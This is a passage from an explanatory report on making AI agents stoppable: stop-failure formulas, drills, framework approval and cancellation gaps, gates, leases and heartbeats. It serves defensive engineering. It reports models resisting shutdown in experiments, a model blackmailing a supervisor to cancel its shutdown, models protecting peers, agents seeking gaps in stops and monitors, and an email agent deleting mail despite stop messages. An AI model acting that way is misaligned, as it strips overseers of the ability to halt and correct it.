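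With one silent fault every five years, λ is 0.2. If the retailer tests its stop once a year, the result is 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1, so the stop fails one time in ten. If it tests every month, the result is 0.2 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.008, so the same stop is twelve times less likely to fail.

A second stop helps further, though less than one might expect. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, a set of slides based on Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, explain how the international standard IEC 61508 handles two identical stops when either one would be enough. A fraction β of faults has a common cause that disables both stops. Leaving out repair time, the average probability that both are out of order is about

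2[(1 − β)λ]² × (T/2) × (T/3) + βλT/2

The first term covers separate faults. Either stop can fail first. It stays broken for T/2 on average, and the other must fail during that time for both to be broken. Both then stay broken for T/3 on average. The second term covers shared faults and treats the two stops as one. With monthly tests and a tenth of faults shared, the first term is about 0.00008 and the second about 0.0008, for a total of 0.0009. Shared faults account for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk. A third stop of the same kind would nearly eliminate the first term but lower the total only to 0.0008.

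When stops have separate faults, those faults must coincide for all the stops to fail, so each extra stop multiplies the probability of total failure by another small number. A single shared fault can disable every stop at once. Two revocation scripts that read the same incomplete list of keys will miss the same key, and two stop buttons that need the same login service will both fail when it is down. The retailer gains more from a second stop that uses a different login, a different network route and a different list than from a third copy of the first.

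Tests also have to cover the whole mechanism. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to calculations under the same standard, includes a separate term for "residual" faults that an incomplete test misses. If the retailer's monthly test catches 90% of faults, and a complete test happens only once a year, the average failure probability rises from about 0.008 to 0.0175, because the 10% of faults that the monthly test misses contribute more than the other 90%. A test that checks only whether the stop button responds is likely to catch fewer than 90% of faults.

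Another approach makes faults visible. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) cuts its own power if it receives no message from its remote stop for 300 milliseconds, so a broken radio link stops the robot instead of leaving it running without a working remote stop. Deochake's credentials similarly become unusable when the parent agent no longer sends regular proof that it is running. Both designs avoid silent failures but cause some unnecessary stops.

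Some of the industrial method fits software badly. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the averaged figure mainly suits hardware, which develops faults over time. A revocation script doesn't wear out, but it can break whenever somebody changes the system around it. The retailer should therefore test after every new tool, key or hosting arrangement, as well as monthly. According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), the standard also uses failure on demand only for functions needed at most once a year. If the retailer's staff pause agents every week, they can count how many attempts fail instead.

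### Running a drill

A useful drill starts with a planted mistake. The retailer could create a few hundred fictional customer records with email addresses it owns, then change the agent's instructions one night so that it wrongly merges some of them. The person planting the mistake records the time but doesn't tell the on-call engineer, since otherwise the drill would measure how quickly someone reacts to an alert they expect. The response should then rely on the real alerts, phone numbers, permissions and keys.

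| Quantity | What to record | What would make the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the first wrong merge to the first alert | Starting the clock at the alert |
| Decision delay | Time from the alert to the order to stop | Warning staff in advance |
| Execution delay | Time from the order until test calls fail at every tool | Accepting a "revoked" message |
| Late effects | Changes and emails that land after the order | Counting only what the harness logged |
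| Coverage | Agents, scheduled jobs and keys that can no longer act, divided by all those started | Using only the list that the stop itself uses |
| Reversibility | Effects repaired without losing later work | Restoring records that nobody has touched since |
| Failure on demand | Failed stops divided by attempts | Repeating one easy scenario |

Before the drill begins, staff should fix which agents, keys and test calls it will include and how long they will keep watching afterwards. Liu and colleagues' monitor does this. It keeps a recorded side effect even if a confirmation arrives late, and it takes evidence of side effects from the file service and the database, not from the gateways under test. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, counts each effect at its commit point, which avoids arguments about whether a queued email has been sent.

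A stop mechanism can pass a narrow test and still have faults. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) checked a desktop harness he had built against a 30-item checklist. The harness passed a test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the checklist's fuller item on stopping. Overall, it met 11 items and failed 14, and Joshi left five untested.

Repeating the same drill also has limits. A stop that works in 30 drills in a row could still fail almost one time in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to one in a hundred takes about 300 drills without a failure, and the calculation assumes that the drills resemble the emergencies. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, reports 5,760 runs but only 12 independent groups of tasks, and it warns that repeating the same tasks does not add new ones. The retailer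 would learn more from varying the tool, the time of night and the person on call than from repeating the same drill.

Few measurements of this kind exist for AI agents. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly time one part of a stop in a laboratory. No published drill appears to follow a deployed business agent from the first harmful action, through an unprepared human's decision, to the last side effect. OpenAI's timeline comes closest, but it describes an incident rather than a drill. Robotics has a better model: *Athena* timed 1,000 switches of a remote emergency stop in each of five settings, including through a building wall. Software teams could automate their execution tests to a similar degree, but they can't test an unprepared engineer a thousand times, so estimates of decision delay will stay rough.

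### When the agent looks for the gap

The industrial formulas assume that faults occur at random and independently of the need for a stop. A capable agent can violate both assumptions. In July, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring, so the activity that made a stop necessary could also have weakened the monitoring meant to detect it.

If a revocation reaches 19 of 20 gateways, a call to a random gateway has a 5% chance of getting through, but an agent that tries every gateway will find the open one. Average detection rates mislead in the same way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes tests of one of Anthropic's monitors in which half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. An agent that settled on one of those attacks could repeat it with little risk of being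 caught.

Extra stops also lose their value if the agent can disable them. An agent with an administrator's key to both of the retailer's stops can disable them together. The shared fraction β is then effectively 1, and the formula gives 0.008, the same as for a single stop. Even that figure is too optimistic, because it assumes the stops fail only by chance, and this agent can make them fail.

When an agent may look for ways around a stop, testers have to search for routes that remain open after the stop and report the worst one they find, regardless of the average. They can also remove access in advance, so that none of the agent's keys open a stop control. The failure rate from random faults is still useful as a minimum. If a stop fails one time in ten because somebody overlooked a key, it will fail at least that often against an agent that is looking for the key.

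## Making pause, rejection, cancellation and timeout take effect

A stop can fail even when the agent isn't trying to get around it. Suppose the retailer decides after the incident that a person must approve every deletion. Its developers get this control from an *agent framework*, a library for writing harnesses that includes an approval pause, a way to cancel a run and often a timeout. In July 2026, Khan published tests of these controls in six widely used frameworks. In each one, he found at least one way for an action to take effect when the user would reasonably think it could not.

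### What happens when someone presses the button

Deletions need approval, so when the model outputs a request to delete record 4417, the framework saves the state of the run, stops working on that step and returns control to the program that started the run. That program shows the request to the engineer. If she approves it, the framework loads the saved state and continues the run. If she rejects it, the deletion should not happen.

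To cancel a run, the framework sends a signal to the running code. The code has to reach a point where it can receive the signal. A tool waiting for a database to reply may not reach that point until the database has already made the change. A timeout works in much the same way, except that a timer triggers it instead of an engineer.

Two features that make frameworks fast and reliable also make these controls harder to enforce. Many frameworks run several branches of a task at once. If one model reply contains calls to delete a record and email the customer, the framework may start both together. Pausing the deletion for approval holds up only that branch, so the email goes out while the engineer is still reading about the deletion. Some frameworks resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step copied an order history before pausing for approval, it copies the history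 again when it resumes.

### Four conditions and six frameworks

Khan turns what users expect of these controls into four conditions. They apply to *gated* side effects, meaning those that a developer has put under a stop control:

- During an approval pause, no gated side effect of the run executes.
- A side effect that a person has rejected never executes.
- After a run resumes, each side effect executes at most once in total.
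- After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further side effect of the run lands.

No framework formally guarantees all of these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and practical guides, and leaves maintainers to say whether a failure is a bug or a design choice. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole workflow, which a reader would be unlikely to take to mean pausing only one branch.

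For each framework, he wrote the smallest workflow that could break a condition, decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and logged when each effect executed. The tests used no AI model because they concern the framework's own code. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Parallel action executes during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
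|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval pause | Not tested | Yes | Past the deadline, but before the report |

When a parallel action ran during the pause, rejecting it had no effect because it had already happened. CrewAI avoids this failure only because it asks for human review after a tool has run. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set by the surrounding program.

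Some of these failures are avoidable, since some frameworks avoid them. Three frameworks keep a record of finished work and don't repeat it. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt. But whether cancellation works can depend on details the engineer never sees. In Python, cancellation stopped a tool written to let the framework interrupt it, but not the same tool running on a separate thread.

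Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions still execute while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions that the framework had scheduled alongside the approval request executed during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same branch executed, nor did any of the 331 actions scheduled for later steps on other branches. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by putting every consequential action directly after its own approval request.

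A more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform for long-running jobs that records each finished action. Temporal did not repeat the earlier action after a pause, but a parallel action still ran during the pause, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which says the running code has to cooperate with cancellation.

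### How often an action escapes

The approval gap opens only if the model calls for a consequential action and makes another call in the same reply. Khan gave several models ten tasks that made this possible and ran each task a hundred times. GPT-4o combined the consequential action with another call in 14% of the runs that reached that action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 live runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 133 of GPT-4o's 300 runs, 56 of Llama 3.3's, 26 of Claude's and none of DeepSeek's. Every time a model combined the calls, the action took effect during the pause.

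That last result reveals little about the models. Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so LangGraph was bound to execute the action once a model had combined the calls. The overall rate of 18% also comes from tasks he selected because they caused the problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine calls more or less often.

The gap rarely appeared on everyday tasks. Khan tested GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer service for shops and airlines. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. Neither model combined a consequential action with a lookup in any of the 71 replies that contained such an action. However, GPT-4o sent several consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such replies.

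This habit depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people about it, the model sent both at once in all 500 runs. The retailer's clean-up looks more like these jobs than the everyday ones, because the agent changes a record and also emails the customer. Such work isn't unusual, since τ-bench's reference solutions make at least two consequential changes in 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks.

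### A gate outside the framework

A framework could close the gap by making every other branch wait for the decision, but it would lose the speed of running branches in parallel. If the other branches keep running, a component separate from them has to track pauses and decisions and check each action against them. Khan built a small program called SoundGate to do this, and put it outside the framework so that it can work with all six frameworks.

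Before a tool changes anything, it submits the action to the gate. The submission contains the run's identifier, a name for the action, such as "delete 4417", and whether it needs approval. The gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
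4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool carries it out.

The gate holds only the actions that the developer has marked as needing approval. Lookups and unmarked changes continue during an approval pause. The retailer would therefore have to mark the confirmation email as well as the deletion, or the email would go out before the deletion was approved.

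When a framework reruns a step, the repeated action must keep its original name, or the gate will treat it as a new action. If two different actions share a name, the gate refuses the second, which is inconvenient, but someone will notice.

With the gate in place, no action escaped in another 1,200 live runs, and the gate blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. It also let legitimate work through, releasing all 20 changes that the agent submitted in 20 τ-bench conversations. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, while a typical conversation lasted more than half a minute. If the gate saves its decisions to disk before replying, so that they survive a crash, the delay rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs connecting in a large company's software would take far longer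 than writing that code.

Khan verified the gate's decision rules with several formal methods. A machine-checked proof covers any number of runs and actions, and an exhaustive search of a small version went through about 75 million states without finding a violation. Both concern a mathematical model of the rules. To check that the working program matches the model, he ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference. He separately checked how the program handles simultaneous requests in a few small cases. The verification uncovered two bugs that ordinary testing had missed, one of which allowed the gate to release the same action twice.

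None of this helps with an action that never reaches the gate. If the retailer adds a tool for text messages and a developer forgets to connect it to the gate, the texts go out whatever the engineer decides. Khan's stronger set-up uses the operating system to block the tools' network connections to anywhere except the gate, so the forgotten tool fails with an error the first time somebody uses it. Changes made through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

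Khan, the sole author, designed the tests, built the repair and evaluated it, though he has published the code so that others can repeat the work. He also found 13 public reports from users with related problems. Five concerned approvals on parallel branches, six concerned repeated work and two concerned cancellation. None of the users described an action executing while they were deciding on it, so the evidence for the most serious failure comes from Khan's own experiments.

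Framework maintainers had merged a partial fix for these problems in runs with a single pause and closed three related bugs in January, but a request to handle several simultaneous pauses properly was still open in July 2026. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its state can make it repeat finished actions. Several other developers reproduced the problem, and three proposed fixes were under discussion.

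### Actions already under way

A gate can refuse an action that arrives after a cancellation, but it can't recall one it has already released. If it has released an email to the mail server, for example, the engineer has to clear the server's queue herself.

Some actions also take effect in stages. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. Khan recommends submitting each stage to the gate separately. If a person approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the customer isn't charged, but the money may still be reserved, and somebody has to release it.

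*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, describes how to withdraw permission during delegated work. The system stops new work, then cancels or contains actions under way, depending on their type of side effect. It reports any agent it could not reach, and records how long the order took to spread and which actions finished before it took effect. If the withdrawal takes longer than a declared limit, people take over.

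Stop orders take time to arrive, too. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in a system of agents spread over three sites. At the busiest site, about one control command in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or more. That would be acceptable for the retailer's clean-up, but not where an effect follows within a second of the alert. Airlock therefore counts a stop order as useful only if it is expected to arrive before the effect. It can also block a wide area first and lift the unnecessary blocks once every site has confirmed.

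### Everything that belongs to a run

Terminating the retailer's agent doesn't stop the work it has delegated, including the second agent's address checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor ends, and recommends passing an interruption on from a supervisor to its sub-agents.

In the system that *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes, cancelling a sub-agent's task kills its process and puts a "cancelled" marker in place of its result. Tasks waiting for that result then go ahead as if it had arrived. If the retailer's system worked like this, cancelling the address check could trigger the merges that depended on it.

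To pass a stop on to other agents, the system needs a *registry*, a list of running agents that shows who owns each one and which agent started it. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a unique, unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner. A registry that relies on people to fill it in will have gaps, as OpenAI found when it took ten days to locate the last copy of its research model's family. Airlock avoids some of these gaps by making registration part of starting an agent. A program on each machine has to approve and record every new sub-agent, and it never gives a sub-agent wider permissions than its parent.

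The list must include more than agents. Zhu and Wang count anything that can carry the stopped run's authority forward, including queued messages, timers, reservations and automatic retries. They propose freezing a list of these when the stop begins, then having every service involved block further effects from the run and account for what it had already accepted. Every message sent must also be matched against a message received, because services can all correctly report empty queues while a message is in transit between them. For example, the harness may have just sent its last email, but the mail server may not have received it yet.

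Stopping everything connected to a run can also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the address-checking agent also works for the retailer's returns department. Shutting it down would halt its work on returns, but leaving it running might let it finish jobs for the stopped clean-up. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only under a permission that does not depend on the clean-up.

A faulty run can also affect agents that it didn't start but that used its output. Zhan and colleagues studied this in a smart-home service, where a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant kept the schedule in memory, so it went on to send wrong commands to a lamp. By the time an alert fired, 7 of these commands had gone through, and a stop could still prevent 13 more.

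Rejecting the faulty schedule at that point prevented none of the 13 wrong commands, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands prevented them, but it also disabled a separate automation agent that had never seen the schedule. Airlock records which agent read what. It followed this record forward from the schedule, blocked all 13 wrong commands and let through all ten of the automation agent's commands. Across the team's tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful effects when the alert fired, so clearing queues would have prevented almost none of them. The retailer's ten emails, however, were already queued, and an engineer has to be ready for both situations.

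Airlock has so far worked under the assumptions that something else raises a correct alert, that every action passes through its own programs and that no agent is trying to evade it. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe how a stop could lose its effect even when no agent means to evade it. In their example, a supervisor tries to close a region to delivery vehicles by withholding new routes, but vehicles keep entering because the agents have learned to save old routes and repair agents have learned to restore broken communication links. Han and Boyle suggest checking for a current permission at the point where vehicles depart, and letting repair agents propose repairs but not carry them out. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It leaves open what to do when agents span several organisations and no administrator controls every copy.

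### Permission that runs out

An engineer can stop an agent she doesn't know about if its permission expires automatically. A *lease* is a permission that expires after a fixed period unless somebody renews it. Leases often depend on a *heartbeat*, a regular message that shows a program is still running.

Suppose each copy of the retailer's harness receives a five-minute lease and renews it every minute. To stop the clean-up, the engineer tells the lease server to stop renewing leases for that run. Every copy then loses its permission within five minutes, including the one the hosting platform started on another machine. This is an external stop only if the database and mail server check the lease themselves, because a faulty harness can carry on if nothing else checks it.

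The lease length limits how many side effects the agent can cause after the engineer gives the order. Between four and five minutes remain on the current lease at that point, so at four side effects a minute, the agent can cause 16 to 20 more. A one-minute lease that the harness renews every 15 seconds would cut this to three or four. But a fault in the lease server could then stop healthy agents after only 45 seconds, whereas with the longer lease they would keep running for at least four minutes.

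A tool can also receive a cancellation through its heartbeats. In Khan's tests of Temporal, a tool that sent regular heartbeats received the cancellation and made no change, while the same tool without heartbeats finished its work after the cancellation.

Each agent can be responsible for renewing the credentials of the sub-agents it delegates to. In Deochake's method, a sub-agent's credentials expire when its parent stops sending proof that it is running. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, singles out this method because it guarantees a limit on how long a sub-agent can outlast its parent. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with an agent's authority at all.

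A program can send regular heartbeats while doing something useless or harmful. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an online account of two agents that passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check came back normal, and people noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. Automatic lease renewal would have let the loop continue. Renewal therefore works better alongside a limit that heartbeats cannot extend, such as a maximum number of steps, a spending cap or a final deadline. Airlock's local programs end any task that exceeds its lease, deadline or quota.

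### When the stop control is out of reach

An agent will eventually check for permission and get no answer. A control *fails closed* if the agent must then stop, and *fails open* if it may continue. Leases fail closed by design, because an agent that gets no answer gets no renewal. A stop flag that the agent looks up before each step can fail either way.

Whether a stop control takes effect depends on small details of the code. Hemingway recommends failing closed and shows a sample agent that checks an external flag before every step. But in the sample, a missing flag counts as permission to run. If somebody misspells the flag's name or deletes the setting, the agent keeps running and the engineer has no working switch.

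SoundGate fails closed, so when Khan shut it down during a session, the next action did not execute. The gate also does not start if its saved record is damaged in the middle, since it might otherwise lose the record of which runs people had cancelled. For approvers who never reply, Khan uses a timer that rejects a held action after a set period, so the agent's owner sees a clear refusal instead of an action that waits forever.

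If all of a company's agents fail closed and depend on one lease server, an outage of that server stops them all. Backup copies reduce this risk. When Khan ran three copies of the gate and killed the lead copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an earlier action. Whether to fail closed also depends on how much harm a missing action would do. The retailer loses little if its clean-up halts until morning, but an agent that keeps a website running could cause an outage by stopping halfway through a repair. Even there, the owner can let harmless lookups continue and fail closed only for actions that are hard to undo.

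### Halting many runs at once

When hundreds of agents cause trouble together, stopping them one by one takes too long. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that act in stages. If traffic between agents suddenly rises, the breakers might first limit the busiest agents and, in the worst case, pause everything non-essential.

OpenAI is building tools to halt test runs by workload type, agent type or test task, which would also let responders stop whole groups at once. On 19 July, one order selecting by task would have stopped every ExploitGym run. Selecting by agent could also have stopped the same research model in other tests. Neither would have stopped the agents running on a different model in a separate test that day, so responders would still have needed to know what to select.

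The tools can only find work that carries the right label. The agents had created six workloads inside OpenAI's systems, and these might not have appeared under ExploitGym. A halt also has to prevent new runs from starting, which OpenAI fully achieved for ExploitGym only on 20 July.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end test runs automatically if staff don't respond to an alert within a short time. This could matter a great deal at weekends. It would not have ended the run of 27 June, because staff did respond.

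## Whether agents obey a request to stop

A gate or a lease restrains an agent regardless of how the model interprets it, but most people first react to a misbehaving agent by telling it to stop. That works only if the message reaches the model, the model recognises it as an instruction, and the model puts it ahead of the task. Experiments and at least one well-known accident show failures at each of these steps. Most of the models involved date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are already out of date.

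### Refusals at login and halts in mid-task

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether a server can ask an agent to leave. The request is a line of text in a fixed format, followed by a plain-English explanation. It resembles robots.txt, the file websites use to ask search engines' crawlers to keep out, and nothing enforces the request. A server can send *deny*, *throttle* or *warn* when an agent logs in, and *halt* once the agent is working.

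Each agent had valid login details and a harmless job. In the main login test, five models had to check how full a server's disk was. In the halt test, the job was a four-part health check, and the halt came after the agent's first or second command.

| Model | Withdrew after "deny" at login | Stopped after "halt" in mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
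| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

(Llama produced garbled output in most of its login runs and never got as far as the notice, so its result says little about obedience.)

A model's behaviour at login did not predict its behaviour later. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at login but never stopped mid-task, while Gemini was the least compliant of the four working models at login but the only one to stop mid-task. A business that has tested one kind of signal has therefore learned little about how a model will respond to the other.

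The milder signals had no measurable effect. Agents that received "throttle" sent about as many commands as agents that received no signal, perhaps because a model has no measure of its own speed. The agent did not pass the warning on in any of the 100 runs with "warn". If the retailer wants its clean-up agent to make only ten changes a minute, the harness has to enforce that limit.

The OpenAI models mentioned the halt in none of 20 runs when Munirathinam added it to the output of a command, and in all 20 when he put the same text into the conversation. They didn't stop in either case, but ran about two and a half more commands on average and finished the health check. When the halt was in the conversation, they tended to mention it only after finishing the check.

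This is weaker evidence of defiance than it sounds, because the remaining commands only read information, and an agent that completes two lookups and then reports the halt may be wrapping up. Munirathinam counted any further command as a failure. That standard would be right for the retailer, because each further step could merge another family. The samples are also small. A result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%, and Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. All these runs used one server and short jobs.

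A further test used a simulated task and six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Agents obeyed the halt in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of its 20 runs. Munirathinam then changed the harness to check every tool result for the halt line and end the run when it found one. This stopped all 120 runs, and none of the 60 runs without a halt ended early.

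The perfect score follows from the design, since the model never gets another turn once the harness detects the halt line. The result confirms that the code works with six different models, but it doesn't cover an agent running in someone else's harness. The method also has a drawback, which is that anyone who can put the halt line into something the agent reads can stop the agent.

### Changing the job halfway through

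Redirecting an agent also depends on the model reading and applying the engineer's message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests this with 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. By default, the message arrives when the agent is 60% of the way through its original course of action. It adds a requirement, corrects a mistake in the request or withdraws a detail.

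After a message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the amended task in about 55% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%. Three open-weight models did so in between 23% and 30% of cases. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

The models used the new information. Opus completed 91 of the amended tasks when it received the added requirement and 22 when it didn't. The difference was larger for corrected tasks, which most models almost never completed without the correction. But the models in the comparison runs never received the full request, so comparing with them doesn't establish how many failures came from the interruption and how many from tasks that were too hard.

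A failed redirection may be hard to spot. When an agent failed both with and without the added requirement, it usually took more steps and produced more text in the interrupted run before it gave up. To an engineer watching activity levels, the agent would appear to be working hard on the new instructions.

None of the interruptions in InterruptBench asked the agent to stop, so the benchmark measures comprehension and skill more than willingness to obey. Its results are still relevant to the retailer's instruction to "merge only where the email address matches too", which adds a requirement to the task. A model that applies added requirements about half the time shouldn't be the only thing enforcing this one.

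### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing whether models would let a computer shut down before they had finished a task. The experiments became the best-known evidence that AI systems resist being switched off, though people still disagree about what the results mean.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the published version of a shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems, which meant it had interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

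The researchers then added instructions to allow the shutdown. A plain one in the user's prompt cut resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Explaining that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and an instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else lowered it to 2%. Munirathinam cites a peak resistance rate of 97% in the same research, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so some other wording or placement must have worked much worse.

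Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a less dramatic explanation, that it was unclear which of the models' two instructions took priority. They ran a similar test with a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to comply. When the prompt also said that shutdown took priority over the maths and described exactly how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording worked in every run with o3 and o4-mini, and it still worked when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced.

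In their most informative test, the shutdown came after the maths was finished, and all three models complied every time. This suggests that the earlier resistance came from a drive to finish the maths, since a drive to keep running for its own sake would have given a model just as much reason to resist afterwards. Gemini may also have been confused. In most of the failures that remained after the 84% result, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

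Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive, and that they too attributed it largely to a drive to complete tasks. They disputed how much the clearer wording proved. They said that an instruction giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested, and that someone who knows about an unwanted behaviour can usually find a prompt that removes it. They had found the shutdown resistance on roughly their second attempt. They also conceded that showing a behaviour exists doesn't explain when or why it occurs.

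The two teams agree about the likely cause and differ mainly over how reassuring it is. Thorstad takes the more reassuring view. He notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, that resistance after clear instructions came largely from one model in thirteen, and that better wording removed much of it. He is criticising the inference that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, and these are good reasons not to draw it.

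They matter less to someone running agents today. The wording that worked took several attempts by researchers who knew exactly which conflict the model would face. An engineer who types "stop" is relying on instructions that a colleague wrote months earlier, probably without thinking about shutdown. Deployed agents normally work with ambiguous priorities. Even the best result for Grok 4 would leave one agent in fifty running, on average.

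### Newer tests and the evidence for resistance

In February 2026, Palisade Research published a demonstration of the same resistance to shutdown in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. A failed request to stop is more serious when the agent controls a robot, but the finding is consistent with earlier results and doesn't establish why the resistance occurs.

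University of California researchers studied models that could affect another model's shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they found models acting to protect their peers, and suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of loyalty or an aversion to causing harm. This gives the retailer a reason not to make one agent responsible for stopping another, unless ordinary code carries out the stop. It isn't evidence that a model would resist its own shutdown.

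The strongest evidence for something beyond task persistence comes from Anthropic's own tests. Thorstad recounts an experiment from the company's 2025 system card for Claude 4 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). In it, the model could work out from fictional company emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

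In a related experiment, Anthropic gave models no particular goal and told them that their replacement would share their aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. They had no unfinished task that could explain this, and Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire to continue, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion that the situation was staged. In these scenarios, the models discovered a plan and acted against it, but nobody asked them to stop. The results are therefore better evidence about whether an agent might obstruct an external stop than about whether it would follow a request.

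### An email agent and four typed messages

In February 2026, an agent kept working through a real inbox while its owner, Summer Yue, typed messages telling it to stop. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was so much larger that it filled the model's working memory and triggered *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary. By Yue's account, the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting emails.

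Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Tom's Hardware reports that she stopped it there by killing the processes.

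Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

OpenClaw's harness may not have recognized Yue's commands to stop, though many people took the incident as a story about an agent that ignored its owner. The harness checks messages for certain phrases and, when one arrives on its own, ends the run without consulting the model. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and made the harness accept punctuation after a stop phrase. At least two of Yue's three commands therefore probably went to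 the model as ordinary conversation without triggering the harness. All three now appear in the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

The model may not have read them in time either. OpenClaw's documentation page *Command queue* explains that an ordinary message normally reaches the model just before its next decision, after any tool already running has finished. If the run can't accept new messages, the message waits until the run ends. A command that loops through an inbox could count as a single running tool, in which case a message would arrive only after the loop had finished. February's version may have behaved differently.

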